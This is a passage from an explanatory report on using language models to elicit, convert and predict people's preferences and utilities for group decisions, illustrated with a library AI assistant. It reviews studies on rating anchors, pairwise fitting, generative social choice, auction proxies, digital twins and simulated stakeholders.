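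With GPT-4o, this method reached 90 percent of the human correlation. Its ratings were also distributed much more like human ratings than direct ratings were, with a similarity of 0.88 compared with 0.26, on a scale where 1 means identical distributions. The method is also easy to inspect, since anyone can read the anchors and argue about them.

This is not yet a method for measuring Ben's preferences. The researchers tuned the anchors by hand on the same 57 surveys they used for the test. On another question, about how relevant the product was, rating the text with a second model call did better (91 percent against 82). The rated answers were full explanations written by models, whereas the human participants' comments in these surveys were often as short as "It's good". The scores also concern average ratings of products, which a method can get right while putting Ana too high and Ben too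 low.

A realistic spread of ratings is even weaker evidence that the ratings are accurate. When the researchers removed the consumers' personal details from Gemini's prompt, the spread became more human-like, but the correlation across products fell from 92 to 50 percent of the human level.

### Asking for an equivalent in money or time

The methods so far produce points on a scale used only for the conversion, whereas money and time are units Ben knows from daily life. The interviewer can ask him directly for an amount, as in the earlier interview, where he would have waited about three days for staff before accepting an answer from the assistant. Alternatively, the eliciting model can work out an equivalent from what he said.

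In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) put the second kind of question in two forms. One asks for the most a person would pay for an item, and the other asks how much the price of one of two offers would have to change before the person was indifferent between them. The answers should agree, but in all six models they often did not. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) finds that models also tend to overestimate what people would pay for features of a hotel room, though less so when the prompt mentions that the person has chosen cheaper rooms before.

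The case for asking the person instead of the model is strong. The answer may still be unreliable if the question is strange, and some people will refuse to put a price on, say, their medical privacy. A refusal does not show that privacy has infinite utility for them, since they may simply dislike the question.

### Fitting utilities to choices

The last method asks only which of two options is better, many times over, and looks for utilities that would explain the answers. The usual formula is the logistic, or Bradley–Terry, model, the S-shaped curve that OPEN also relies on:

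P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(a) − u(b))).

A utility gap of 1 gives the better option a 73 percent chance of being chosen, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88 percent chance. The program estimates the gap from the choices a person makes. If Ben picks staff over direct answers in 88 of 100 comparable situations, the fitted gap is about 2. Nobody would ask him 100 times, so the program assumes that utility depends on a few features, such as waiting time and the chance of an error, and uses each choice to learn about all the options that share those features.

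People and models both seem to compare options more reliably than they rate them. But the numbers fitted to those comparisons are measured in units of the person's own inconsistency. If Ben is tired and picks staff only 73 times out of 100, the gap between his fitted numbers falls from 2 to 1, and he appears to care half as much. Whitfill and Slocum's objection to inferring strength from consistency applies fully here. To show what Ben would give up, the comparisons need to vary the stakes, such as by adding a longer wait or a higher price.

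### Systems that combine these steps

Researchers have built several systems that turn ordinary language into utilities or choices. The systems differ mainly in how much of the arithmetic the language model does.

*Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin, Korikov and colleagues, 2024) presents an early method, PEBOL, for recommending things like films. It uses written descriptions of the films and a person's replies to questions such as whether they want a children's film. A small language model estimates the probability, w, that each film fits the reply. The output is a belief about each film's utility between 0 and 1, stored as two counts that both start at 1. Each reply adds w to the film's first count and 1 − w to its second, and the estimated utility is the first count divided by the total. If a film fits the first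 reply with probability 0.9, its estimated utility rises from 0.5 to 1.9/3, or about 0.63.

With the language models of the time, PEBOL scored up to 0.27 in simulated ten-turn conversations on a measure that rewards placing the right item near the top of the list, compared with 0.17 for the best language model working alone. The estimate is doubtful as a measure of preference intensity because w is the confidence that a film matches the request. Someone who says "I suppose I could watch a cartoon" is asking for the same films as someone who says "I desperately want a cartoon", but cares less about getting one.

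*LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents two versions of LISTEN, a method for choosing from a table of options based on a single written statement of someone's priorities. In the first, a language model gives each attribute a weight, a program finds the option with the highest weighted sum, and the model looks at that option in full and revises the weights. In the second, the model picks a winner from each of several random batches of options, then picks one of those winners. The second version outputs a choice but no utilities, so it would be of little use to a decision rule that needs Ben's utility for every option.

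The test covered two sets of flights, a set of headphones and 4,938 possible university exam timetables. For each, one experienced person wrote a statement and ranked the best options. Both versions tended to beat random choice, equal weights and a model that ranked everything at once. The version with weights performed poorly when the statement contained strict limits, such as a maximum budget, because in a weighted sum, enough of one good thing can always make up for a lack of another. It did better on headphones when the researchers dropped the limits.

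Four other people read the same written statements and tried to pick what the writer would want. Some came very close, while many of their choices were not on the writer's list. The sample is tiny, but if human readers interpret the same statement so differently, a precise set of weights derived from it probably depends a good deal on the model's guesses.

*LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) relies less on the language model. After seeing some results, such as several car designs, the person answers questions in their own words. The language model then uses everything the person has said to label which result they would prefer in each of up to 64 pairs per round. A statistical model fits utilities to those labels and tracks the uncertainty of each utility, so it can tolerate some wrong labels and select what to try next.

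On ten simulated problems, LILO found good options faster than systems that received exact ratings or comparisons. Early on, one message could be as useful as 8 to 16 comparisons, because a remark like "cost matters most, and anything under an hour is fast enough" settles many pairs at once. The advantage faded as the other systems collected more data. Pairwise labels gave better results than asking the model for utilities from 0 to 1, although Ford and colleagues point out that this test also changed other things, including which options the system went on to examine. All the respondents were language models with a written description of their own true utility function, which Ben does not have.

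Using the language model for ordering rather than measuring also paid off in a study of rented homes. Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff (2026), in *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space*, had a model interview simulated renters and produce a starting guess, or prior, about the weight of each feature, along with limits such as the highest acceptable rent. The renters then answered 25 pairwise questions, and the researchers measured how often the fitted utilities put two homes in the right order:

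| Starting guess | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Weights stated by the model after the interview | 48.8% |
| Weights drawn at random, with a wider range for features the model ranked higher | 61.3% |
| The same handmade weights for everyone | 60.5% |

Guessing would get 50 percent, so starting from the stated weights was worse than guessing, probably because the weights were wrong but treated as reliable, and 25 answers weren't enough to correct them. The ranking did much better, but its lead over the handmade weights is well within the margin of error, so the interview added very little information specific to each renter. The researchers suspect, plausibly but without having tested it, that the handmade weights did well because all the simulated renters wanted low rents, and that interviews would help more with a more varied population.

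### Keeping the person's priorities explicit

Most of these systems end with one number per option. Flanigan and Si (2026) argue in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that this can misrepresent a person with conflicting priorities. Ben may want accurate advice, which favours staff, but also want to keep his tablets private from a neighbour in the queue, which favours the assistant. If he must choose, he may pick each about half the time, and the logistic formula will then give him a gap of zero, the same as for someone who has no interest in the matter.

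People can't express some priorities by comparing options in a single case. Ben, for example, might want the library to treat everyone equally, but whether a particular answer does that depends on what other people get in other cases.

Flanigan and Si propose asking people directly about their priorities, through text and structured questions, and using the answers to interpret any later comparisons. They also suggest letting people say they are torn or indifferent. In their simulations, such reports considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn preferences accurately.

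In a system built this way, the language model could just help Ben put his priorities into words and translate his answers, while a separate, readable model held the weights and did the arithmetic. Two other papers suggest that this is workable. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) puts a preference model's inferences into plain language so that somebody can edit them. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026) finds that a compact, readable table can keep most of what makes text useful for predicting preferences. The decision rule still needs a single utility for each option, so somebody has to say how accuracy and privacy combine. But Ben can see the proposed weights and object to them, which he can't do when a model turns his transcript straight into a score of 5.

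### A loud speaker and a quiet one

Suppose two more library users, Dana and Eli, care equally about the choice between direct answers (A) and referral to staff (C). Dana wants A and Eli wants C. A simple conversion reads their words and assigns each a gap between the two options:

| | What they say | Gap from the wording | Extra wait they would accept to get their way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | "I'd absolutely hate being sent to staff." | 8 points for A | 20 minutes |
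| Eli | "I'd slightly prefer to ask a person, if that's all right." | 3 points for C | 20 minutes |

Under the sum rule, A beats C by 5 points only because Dana talks more forcefully, and she may not be exaggerating on purpose. The Nash product rule partly corrects for this, because inflating all of one person's gains by the same factor doesn't change which option wins. It doesn't help if Dana is emphatic only about things she dislikes, or if Eli's politeness shrinks some of his numbers more than others.

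Direct evidence on how much a real speaker's dialect, fluency or politeness changes these scores is hard to find. The tests of LISTEN used statements from only one person per task, and the others used simulated users, so they can't settle the question. One hint comes from Maier and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o reacted very strongly to one description of a tight budget and attributed this to its drastic wording about being "in danger". A library could check this itself by writing the same preference in several styles, including a second-language speaker's, and seeing whether the score changes.

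Asking everyone the same trade-off question avoids much of the problem. Dana and Eli would both wait 20 minutes, so their preferences correctly cancel out when measured in minutes. The words "absolutely" and "slightly" don't enter the calculation.

But the answer depends on what a minute costs each of them as well as on how much they care:

minutes accepted = utility gap ÷ utility lost per minute.

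In a second version of the story, Dana is retired and Eli has two jobs, so each minute is worth three times as much to Eli. If both still accept 20 minutes, Eli cares three times as much as Dana, but their identical answers don't show it. Measuring how much people care in money has the same problem. In the surveys that Maier and colleagues used, people who described their budgets as tight were less likely to say they would buy a product, whatever they may have thought of it.

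Asking people what they would give up in both time and money can show whether the choice of unit changes their relative weights. Suppose Dana would give up 20 minutes or 30 dollars to get her preferred option, and Eli would give up 20 minutes or 5 dollars to get his. They have equal weight if the library counts minutes, but Dana has six times Eli's weight if it counts dollars. Dividing the dollar amounts by income might narrow the gap, but that requires an assumption about how quickly a dollar's value to people falls as they get richer. The library still has to choose a unit and justify it to both of them.

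## Predicting a person's views on options they were never asked about

Suppose the library decides separately how its assistant should handle medical, legal, tax, housing and immigration questions. Three ways to handle each of the five topics gives 3⁵ = 243 possible policies, and Ben won't answer questions about all of them. If the options are pieces of text, such as possible wordings of a notice to users, there is no practical limit to their number, and some won't be written until after the interviews. So most of Ben's utilities will have to be imputed. Unlike Chen, Ben gave an interview that these predictions can be based on.

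### Rating statements nobody has read

*Generative Social Choice*, by Sara Fish and colleagues, builds a group decision on predictions of this kind. The aim is to sum up the opinions of many people in a short list of statements, each representing an equal share of them. The process relies on two queries to a language model:

- **The rating query** takes one person and one statement, and returns the utility that the statement would have for that person.
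- **The writing query** takes a group of people and a number r, and returns the statement whose r-th highest utility in the group is as large as possible. If r is the size of the whole group, the statement has to suit even its least satisfied member. If r is 1, it only has to suit one person.

With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The process assigns them as follows:

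1. The writing query, with r = 20, produces a statement.
2. The rating query finds the 20 people who would rate it highest, and the process assigns them to it.
3. Those 20 leave the pool, and the process starts again with the other 80.

If the model answers both queries perfectly, the outcome satisfies balanced justified representation. This means that if everyone in a group of at least 20 people would rate some possible statement 5 or higher, even one nobody has written, then at least one of them is assigned a statement they would rate 5 or higher. The same holds for every other rating level. The reason is that the whole group is still in the pool until its first member is assigned a statement, so the writing query could return a statement that 20 people in the pool would rate 5 or higher. The statement it does return must therefore be one that all 20 people assigned to it, including that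 first member, would rate 5 or higher.

The process never adds ratings together, so the distances between them don't matter. This makes it less demanding than the sum rule, and errors that leave the order of the ratings unchanged don't affect the result. It does assume that a 5 from Ana means the same as a 5 from Ben.

Fish and colleagues tested the rating query on 100 people in the United States, who wrote about their views on abortion. They also rated how well each of five statements captured those views, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"), and explained their ratings. GPT-4o received one person's written answers and four of their ratings, and predicted the fifth. The prediction was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each digit. Holding out each statement in turn gave 500 predictions.

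The predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two true ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It rarely got the order wrong unless the true ratings were only one step apart. It did nearly as well when comparing two people's ratings of the same statement (83.3 percent) and slightly better with one person's ratings of two statements (87.4 percent), so its predictions didn't just reflect which statements were popular or which people gave high ratings.

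That is accurate enough for a process that depends on order. It is less reassuring for the sum rule, because 0.93 on a 0-to-6 scale corresponds to about 1.5 points on the library's 0-to-10 scale, and A beat B there by only one point. Abortion is also probably an easy subject for prediction, since many people have settled views on it and their ratings of four positions reveal a lot about the fifth. Predicting Ben's views on how an AI assistant should handle tax questions may be harder, because he may never have thought about it.

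The writing query was harder to build. GPT-4o wrote good compromise statements for a given group but was bad at finding people who could agree with each other. The researchers therefore had it score each person on 50 opinions taken from the participants' answers, and used an ordinary clustering program to group people with similar scores. The model then wrote statements for several of these groups, and the researchers used the rating query to choose the best one.

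A fresh sample of 100 people rated the five finished statements. The researchers then used these ratings to match 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. The average was 5.31, and 84 people gave the statement they were matched to a 5 or a 6. Five statements that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt containing everyone's opinions did nearly as well, with an average of 5.15 and 78 people giving a 5 or a 6. Because the matching relied on the new participants' real ratings, the pilot shows that the statements were good but does not show how well the model could have predicted who would like which.

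### What an error does to the guarantee

The proof above requires perfect predictions. In a 2025 sequel, subtitled *The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia work out how much of the guarantee still holds if any predicted utility can be wrong by up to β. Their modified process works down from the highest utility level, looking for statements with enough support at each level.

The guarantee weakens by 2β. Suppose β is 1 and 20 people would all rate some statement 5. With perfect predictions, at least one of them gets a statement they would rate 5 or higher. With errors of up to 1, the guaranteed rating drops to 3. The error counts twice because the model may underrate the good statement, predicting a 4 for everyone in the group, and overrate a worse one, predicting a 4 where the true rating is 3. The process may then choose the worse statement.

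Errors in the writing query add to this. If it returns statements worth up to δ less to people than they should be, the total loss in utility is 2β + δ, and Boehmer and colleagues prove that no other process using the same queries can guarantee a smaller loss. If it finds statements with only 80 percent of the best statement's support, the guarantee covers groups of 25 people instead of 20.

The 0.93 figure can't be used for β in this formula, because it is an average error and β is the largest error for any person and any statement. Nobody can measure β for an unlimited set of statements. The formula is more useful for showing how errors enter the process than for certifying a particular result. In simulations with random errors, the slates were much more proportional than the worst case allows.

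### Bidding on a person's behalf

Auctions of several items also have too many options to ask about. Six items can form 64 bundles, counting the empty one, and a bundle isn't always worth the sum of its parts. A digital pencil, for example, is worth little without a tablet. Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, tested proxies, which are programs that interview a bidder and then bid for them.

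Each proxy gives the auctioneer a list of bundles with values. The auctioneer works out which allocation has the highest total value, sets prices, and asks whether each bidder is happy with their bundle at those prices. The proxy of an unhappy bidder learns more and submits a new list. To learn more, a proxy can ask:

- **A value question**, such as what the tablet and pencil together are worth to the bidder.
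- **A demand question**, which gives prices for all the bundles and asks if the bidder would rather have a different one.
- **An open question**, which the model words itself. Only some of the proxies ask one, at the start.

A traditional proxy, which has no language model, gives each unlisted bundle the value of the highest-valued listed bundle it contains. If the bidder values the tablet at $200 and has said nothing else, the tablet and pencil together also count as $200. The best language-model proxies estimate a value for every unlisted bundle from the transcript and multiply each estimate by 0.75.

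The proxies discount their guesses because prices in this auction depend on the bids. If a proxy guesses $80 for a bundle worth $70 to the bidder, the bidder could pay $80 and lose $10. With the discount, the proxy bids $60. An inflated guess can also push the price of a bundle so high that the bidder misses out on something they would have been glad to get.

The library shouldn't copy this. Nobody there pays according to their utilities, and discounting only the guesses would penalize any option that Ben happened not to discuss. For example, a predicted 8 for a new option D would become a 6, while his 9 for C would stay a 9.

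Huang and colleagues measured efficiency, the total value that bidders received as a share of the highest possible total. The traditional proxy needed about ten interactions with each bidder to reach 75 percent efficiency. A proxy that guessed the values of bundles it hadn't asked about needed four, and one that also asked an open question needed two. A language model that chose the questions but didn't guess the missing values still needed about ten. The reduction therefore came from the guesses and the open question, not from choosing better bundles to ask about. In Bose and colleagues' simulations, too, most of the improvement came from knowing which preferences go together.

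Guesses alone are less useful when the goal is the best possible allocation. The researchers built a hybrid that switches to the traditional questions after ten rounds and gradually phases out its guesses. Its allocations improved quickly at first and eventually reached the best possible one, but it took about ten more interactions than the traditional proxy to learn a bidder's values exactly.

The 27 bidders in these auctions were language models, not people. They had written descriptions of their preferences, including dollar values for some bundles and a method for valuing the others. GPT-4o-mini played both the bidders and the proxies, so it was in effect guessing its own answers. This is less of a worry because another company's model derived similar values from the same descriptions, but real bidders have no description that determines the value of every bundle. The researchers also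 assumed that bidders told their proxies the truth. The fivefold saving is a reason to try the method on people, but it is weak evidence of how large the saving would be with them.

### Normalised accuracy

People don't always agree with themselves. Someone who fills in the same survey twice, two weeks apart, will change some answers, so even an excellent prediction of their first answers will sometimes miss. Researchers allow for this by reporting normalised accuracy:

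normalised accuracy = share of a person's answers that the model matches ÷ share that the person matches on a second asking.

The best-known example is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 adults in the United States for about two hours each about their life stories and views on social issues. The participants then took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. For each person, the researchers gave a language model the interview transcript and told it to answer 150 of the survey's questions as that person would. In the current version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched 69.4 percent of people's answers, while people matched 79.5 percent of their own answers when they retook the survey. Dividing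 the first figure by the second gives a normalised accuracy of about 0.87.

This score is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that ignores the individual and always gives the most common answer would match 59.3 percent of answers, for a normalised accuracy of 0.75. The interview closes half of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency.

Normalised accuracy can also exceed 1. Suppose Ben answers a yes-or-no question inconsistently, saying yes 80 percent of the time. If he answers it twice, his answers will match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model that always predicts yes will be right 80 percent of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.80 ÷ 0.68, or about 1.18. The model scores above 1 because it always gives Ben's more common answer, not because it knows his views better than he does.

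### How much an interview adds

Many simulations of people use only demographics, such as age, gender, race and party. Park and colleagues compared that approach with several others:

| Information about the person | Answers matched | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer) | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 0.87 |
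| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

Predictions from demographics were hardly more accurate than guessing the most common answer. The interview improved on demographics by 9 percentage points, or 11 points of normalised accuracy. The gap was larger in the original 2024 version, where interviews reached about 85 percent normalised accuracy and demographics about 70, according to *Identity from the Outside* (2026).

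The interview doesn't have to last two hours. When the researchers randomly deleted 80 percent of each transcript, the model matched 67.1 percent of answers, keeping about three quarters of the full transcript's gain over demographics. A bullet-point summary did almost as well as the full text, which suggests that the content matters more than the person's way of talking. Although the researchers removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview's, the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten. They also provided a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten, for example when a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

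A second line of research builds "digital twins" from long questionnaires instead of interviews. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes a public dataset of more than 2,000 people in the United States who each answered over 500 questions. Models given a person's answers predicted that person's answers to other questions 87 percent as accurately as people repeated their own. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested.

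In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) compared the twins with simpler simulations, which that test didn't do. They invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and the sharing of news, and compared them with their twins on 164 outcomes. Accuracy for each answer was 1 minus the error as a fraction of the scale's range, so predicting 6 when the person said 5 on a 1-to-7 scale scores 0.83.

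| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The full questionnaire did not make the twins significantly more accurate than 14 demographic facts did. It helped tell people apart, which is what the correlation measures, though a correlation of 0.20 is still very low. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins given only demographics might answer 3 for both, and twins given the full data might answer 3 and 5. Both sets of answers are off by 1 on average, but only the second shows which person feels less in control.

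It's hard to say exactly why Park and colleagues' interviews helped so much more. The questions were different. The General Social Survey covers politics, religion and work, which also came up in the interviews, while many of the new studies covered topics that were not in the twins' questionnaire. The models were different too. Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, although GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall. Their twins' answers were closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own. Park and colleagues found the opposite with Claude Opus 5.5 and both kinds of data. Their simulations agreed with the real person 73 percent of the time and with a generic simulation 64 percent.

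The difference in questions is probably the more useful clue for the library. A ten-minute interview with Ben about the assistant may predict his view of a new option better than a two-hour interview about his childhood, though nobody has tested this. Most libraries would have to conduct that interview themselves. As *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out, both lines of research depend on data that people supplied specifically for building twins. It's less clear whether the library could save money by giving the model a summary of Ben's answers instead of the full text. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed, since a summary did worse than the full answers in the original tests of the Twin-2K-500 data.

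The studies also differ on whether predictions are worse for some people than for others. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. In the study by Park and colleagues, when predictions used both interviews and surveys, accuracy varied by education and income no more than the consistency of people's own answers did.

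### Averages, individuals and intensities

A prediction method that describes a group well can still describe its members badly. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the difference can be. The researchers went back to 530 people in 52 countries who had described what they wanted from AI two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of a chatbot on four kinds of topic and ranked them blind each time. GPT-4o then played each person, using their demographics and their own descriptions of their values and how AI should behave. It ranked the versions under two conditions, either after reading the person's real conversations or after holding its own.

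Across the whole group, estimates of each chatbot's overall strength from simulated rankings correlated with those from real rankings at 0.99 when GPT-4o read the real conversations and 0.98 when it held its own conversations. But there were only four chatbots, and when GPT-4o read the real conversations, the simulated rankings put the top two in the wrong order. Although the real gap between those two was small, the error would have changed the winner.

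For individuals, the simulations named the person's favourite 40.1 percent of the time after reading the real conversations, and 32.3 percent of the time after holding their own. Guessing would give 25 percent. People's own ratings and rankings, collected in the same session, agreed on the favourite 68.8 percent of the time. (This is a different benchmark from a second asking weeks later, so the results aren't directly comparable with normalised accuracy in the other studies.)

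One of the errors shows how group averages can be accurate even when predictions about individuals are wrong. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the first chatbot in its list best 44.9 percent of the time and the last one 7.2 percent of the time. The researchers shuffled the order for every trial, so each chatbot benefited equally and the bias largely cancelled out across the group, but it still made the predictions of individual people's rankings less accurate.

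How accurate predictions about individuals need to be depends on their use. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) proposed language models as agents for "augmented democracy", in which software predicts citizens' choices between policies. An estimate of what the whole electorate wants can be accurate despite many individual errors if the errors cancel out, but an agent that votes for one citizen has to predict that citizen's choices correctly.

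How strongly people feel about options is the hardest thing to predict, and there is little evidence on it. Kirk and colleagues asked the real participants to rate each chatbot from 0 to 100 and to state the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to it, but they judged the simulations' accuracy on rankings. Even the real participants' ratings and payment amounts agreed on the top chatbot only 72.3 percent of the time.

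In a small check, Boehmer and colleagues had GPT-4o estimate how much each of 51 users of an online consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, agreed with ten statements, five the user had voted for and five they had voted against. They tried two quite different prompts. With each prompt, 84 percent of users got a higher average score on the statements they had supported than on those they had opposed. But the size of this gap for each user was barely correlated between the two prompts (0.13). The researchers present the low correlation as evidence that the prompts work independently. The results also suggest that the model usually identified which statements people liked, but that its estimate of who felt strongly depended on the prompt.

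The economic games in the study by Park and colleagues come closer to measuring how much people care, because participants had to decide how much real money to give up, for example to share with a stranger. The two-hour interviews improved predictions of what people said they believed, but did not improve predictions of these decisions. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations based on the interviews were off by 0.28 on average, compared with 0.27 for simulations based only on demographics and 0.28 for guessing the average choice for everyone. When participants repeated the games, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21 on average.

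Predictions also tend to be too similar. In the study by Peng and colleagues, twins' answers varied less than real people's on 154 of 164 outcomes, because the model stayed close to the answer it would have given for anyone. This can change the result under the sum rule. Suppose eight of ten library users would each gain 1 point if the library chose a new option D over C, and the other two would each lose 6. The total is 8 − 12 = −4, so C wins. If the predictions move everyone halfway towards the majority's answer, the eight stay at 1 and the two move from −6 to −2.5. The total becomes 8 − 5 = 3, so D wins, even though the model correctly predicted which option each person preferred.

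## Filling in values for people who were never interviewed

Chen never gave an interview, so the library has to estimate Chen's 6, 5 and 2 from other people's answers, from text that other people wrote, or from a model's general picture of someone like Chen. How good that evidence can be depends on why Chen wasn't interviewed.

### Four reasons for a missing answer

| Who is missing | Library example | What a simulation could rest on | Can anyone check it? |
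|---|---|---|---|
| People nobody asked | Chen, who has a library card but got no invitation | Interviews with similar users, Chen's own records | Yes, by asking Chen |
| People nobody can reach | Someone who sleeps rough and comes in to keep warm | Surveys of people in similar situations, accounts from charities | Partly, if staff manage to find a few of them |
| People who can't speak for themselves | A toddler, or a user with advanced dementia | Behaviour, past statements, reports from carers | Only indirectly |
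| People who don't exist yet | Children born during a long contract for the assistant | Trends, and assumptions about what people will always need | Not before the decision |

Whatever keeps people out of interviews tends to keep them out of other data too. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) points out that 37 percent of the world's population has never used the internet, and that some cultures pass on more by speech than in writing. Language models' training data contains very little text by either group.

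Carers know a lot about people who can't speak for themselves, but they also have their own priorities. The same paper gives the example of autistic people, many of whom wanted accommodations and less stigma while relatives and carers pressed for medical treatment. A model that learned about autism mostly from relatives would probably repeat the relatives' priorities.

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) lists exploring possible futures as one benefit of simulation. But what future people want depends partly on the decision itself. A child who grows up with the assistant may find it stranger to ask a librarian about tablets than a child who grows up without it. A simulation would have to assume one of these futures before it could estimate how much people will care about each option.

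### Ways to build a simulated stakeholder

The most common method is the demographic persona, a prompt that tells the model to answer as, say, a 70-year-old retired bus driver. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, called this silicon sampling. Some kinds of people write far more of the internet than others, so a model asked what "people" think gives a skewed answer. Their remedy was to take the backgrounds from a representative survey:

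share choosing x = Σ P(x | b) × P(b),

where b is a background, P(b) is its share of the real population, and P(x | b) is the model's estimate for people with that background. Suppose 70 percent of library users are over 60, and the model expects 20 percent of them and 60 percent of younger users to want direct answers. The estimate is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 32 percent. The survey corrects the mix of people. If the model is wrong about what older users want, the formula keeps the mistake.

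Researchers can also train the model on people's real answers. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. On studies left out of the training data, its answers matched the distribution of human answers 26 percent better than before training and 13 percent better than GPT-4o's did.

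A third method is to train a model on text that members of a group wrote, such as letters, testimony or forum posts. This avoids a weakness of personas. Ordinary training text rarely records who wrote it, so a model learns what outsiders write about a group along with what the group writes about itself. But the people who write may not be typical of the group. A forum about a chronic illness probably attracts the patients most troubled by it, so a model trained on the forum could overstate how much other patients care.

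Finally, a model can act as an advocate, arguing for someone's interests instead of predicting their answer. That may be all anyone can do for a toddler. But a good advocate makes the strongest case available, so a program that turned advocates' arguments into utilities would favour whichever group was easiest to argue for persuasively.

*Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, describes a mock referendum on transit policy in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet voted as residents of different communities in Chicago and Houston. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly drops the option with the fewest first choices, decided the winner. The results looked plausible and responded to local conditions, but each model had its own biases. The benchmark was what an optimisation program would choose, so the comparison doesn't show whether the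 votes match what residents want.

### A simulated citizen assembly

In a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group of people discusses a public question and tries to reach a conclusion. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, simulated one and then retrained a model to share its preferences:

1. They sampled profiles from the US Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey, with each person's age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state. They then assigned each profile to the Democratic or Republican party at random.
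2. They wrote 12,746 questions, each asking which of two outcomes is better. The outcomes ranged from a national carbon tax to receiving a kayak.
3. For each question, Llama 3.3 70B played six citizens, who each voted for one outcome.
4. The share of votes became the target. If four of the six chose the carbon tax, the target was 0.67.
5. They trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 80 percent of the questions until its own probability of choosing each outcome was close to the target.

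The training minimised −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), where p is the share of citizens who chose the first outcome and q is the model's probability of choosing it. This is smallest when q equals p. A second term penalised changes in how the model processed ordinary text, so that the model wouldn't lose its other abilities.

The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent on the questions held back for testing. Its political bias also fell visibly.

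A model can therefore learn a simulated group's preferences and apply them to new questions. But we don't know whether real Americans share those preferences, because no real person voted on any of the questions. Party labels were assigned at random, so a rancher in Wyoming was as likely to be a Democrat as a professor in Massachusetts, and nobody was an independent. The prompt also told the model not to assume that Democrats were far left or that Republicans were moderate, which pushes Democrats toward the center and Republicans away from it. Six votes is a small sample. If the population were evenly divided, six random citizens would split three to three only 31 percent of the time. The procedure also left out discussion, which is much of the purpose of a real assembly.

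The pooling is a bigger problem than any of these for measuring how much people care. Suppose five citizens slightly prefer a new park and the sixth badly needs a clinic. The target for the park is 83 percent. If someone later fitted utilities to the retrained model's choices, the park would lead by a wide margin, but that margin would reflect how many people preferred it, not how much any of them cared.

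### Predicting a vote or judging someone's interests

An absent person's representative could do what that person would do, or what seems best for them. Political theorists call the first a delegate and the second a trustee. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using 100 American voters invented by GPT-4o, each with a short biography.

As a delegate, a model predicted how each voter would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it rated from 0 to 100 how well off the voter would be after a yes and after a no in each of six five-year periods, and a formula added up the ratings:

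U = Σ αᵗ uₜ, for t = 0 to 5.

The trustee voted for the option with the higher total. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Suppose the model thinks a limit on carbon emissions would leave a coal miner at 30, 50, 70, 70, 70 and 70, and that having no limit would leave the miner at 60 and then 50 in every later period. With α = 1, the totals are 360 and 310, so the trustee votes for the limit. With α = 0.5, they are about 88 and 108, so it votes against. (In another version, the model gave only a short-term and a long-term rating.)

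The researchers also asked each model for its own view, with no voter in the prompt. On contested policies, such as the minimum wage and abortion, trustees that gave the long term heavy weight moved towards that default:

| Model | Delegate votes matching the model's default | Trustee votes matching it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
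| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

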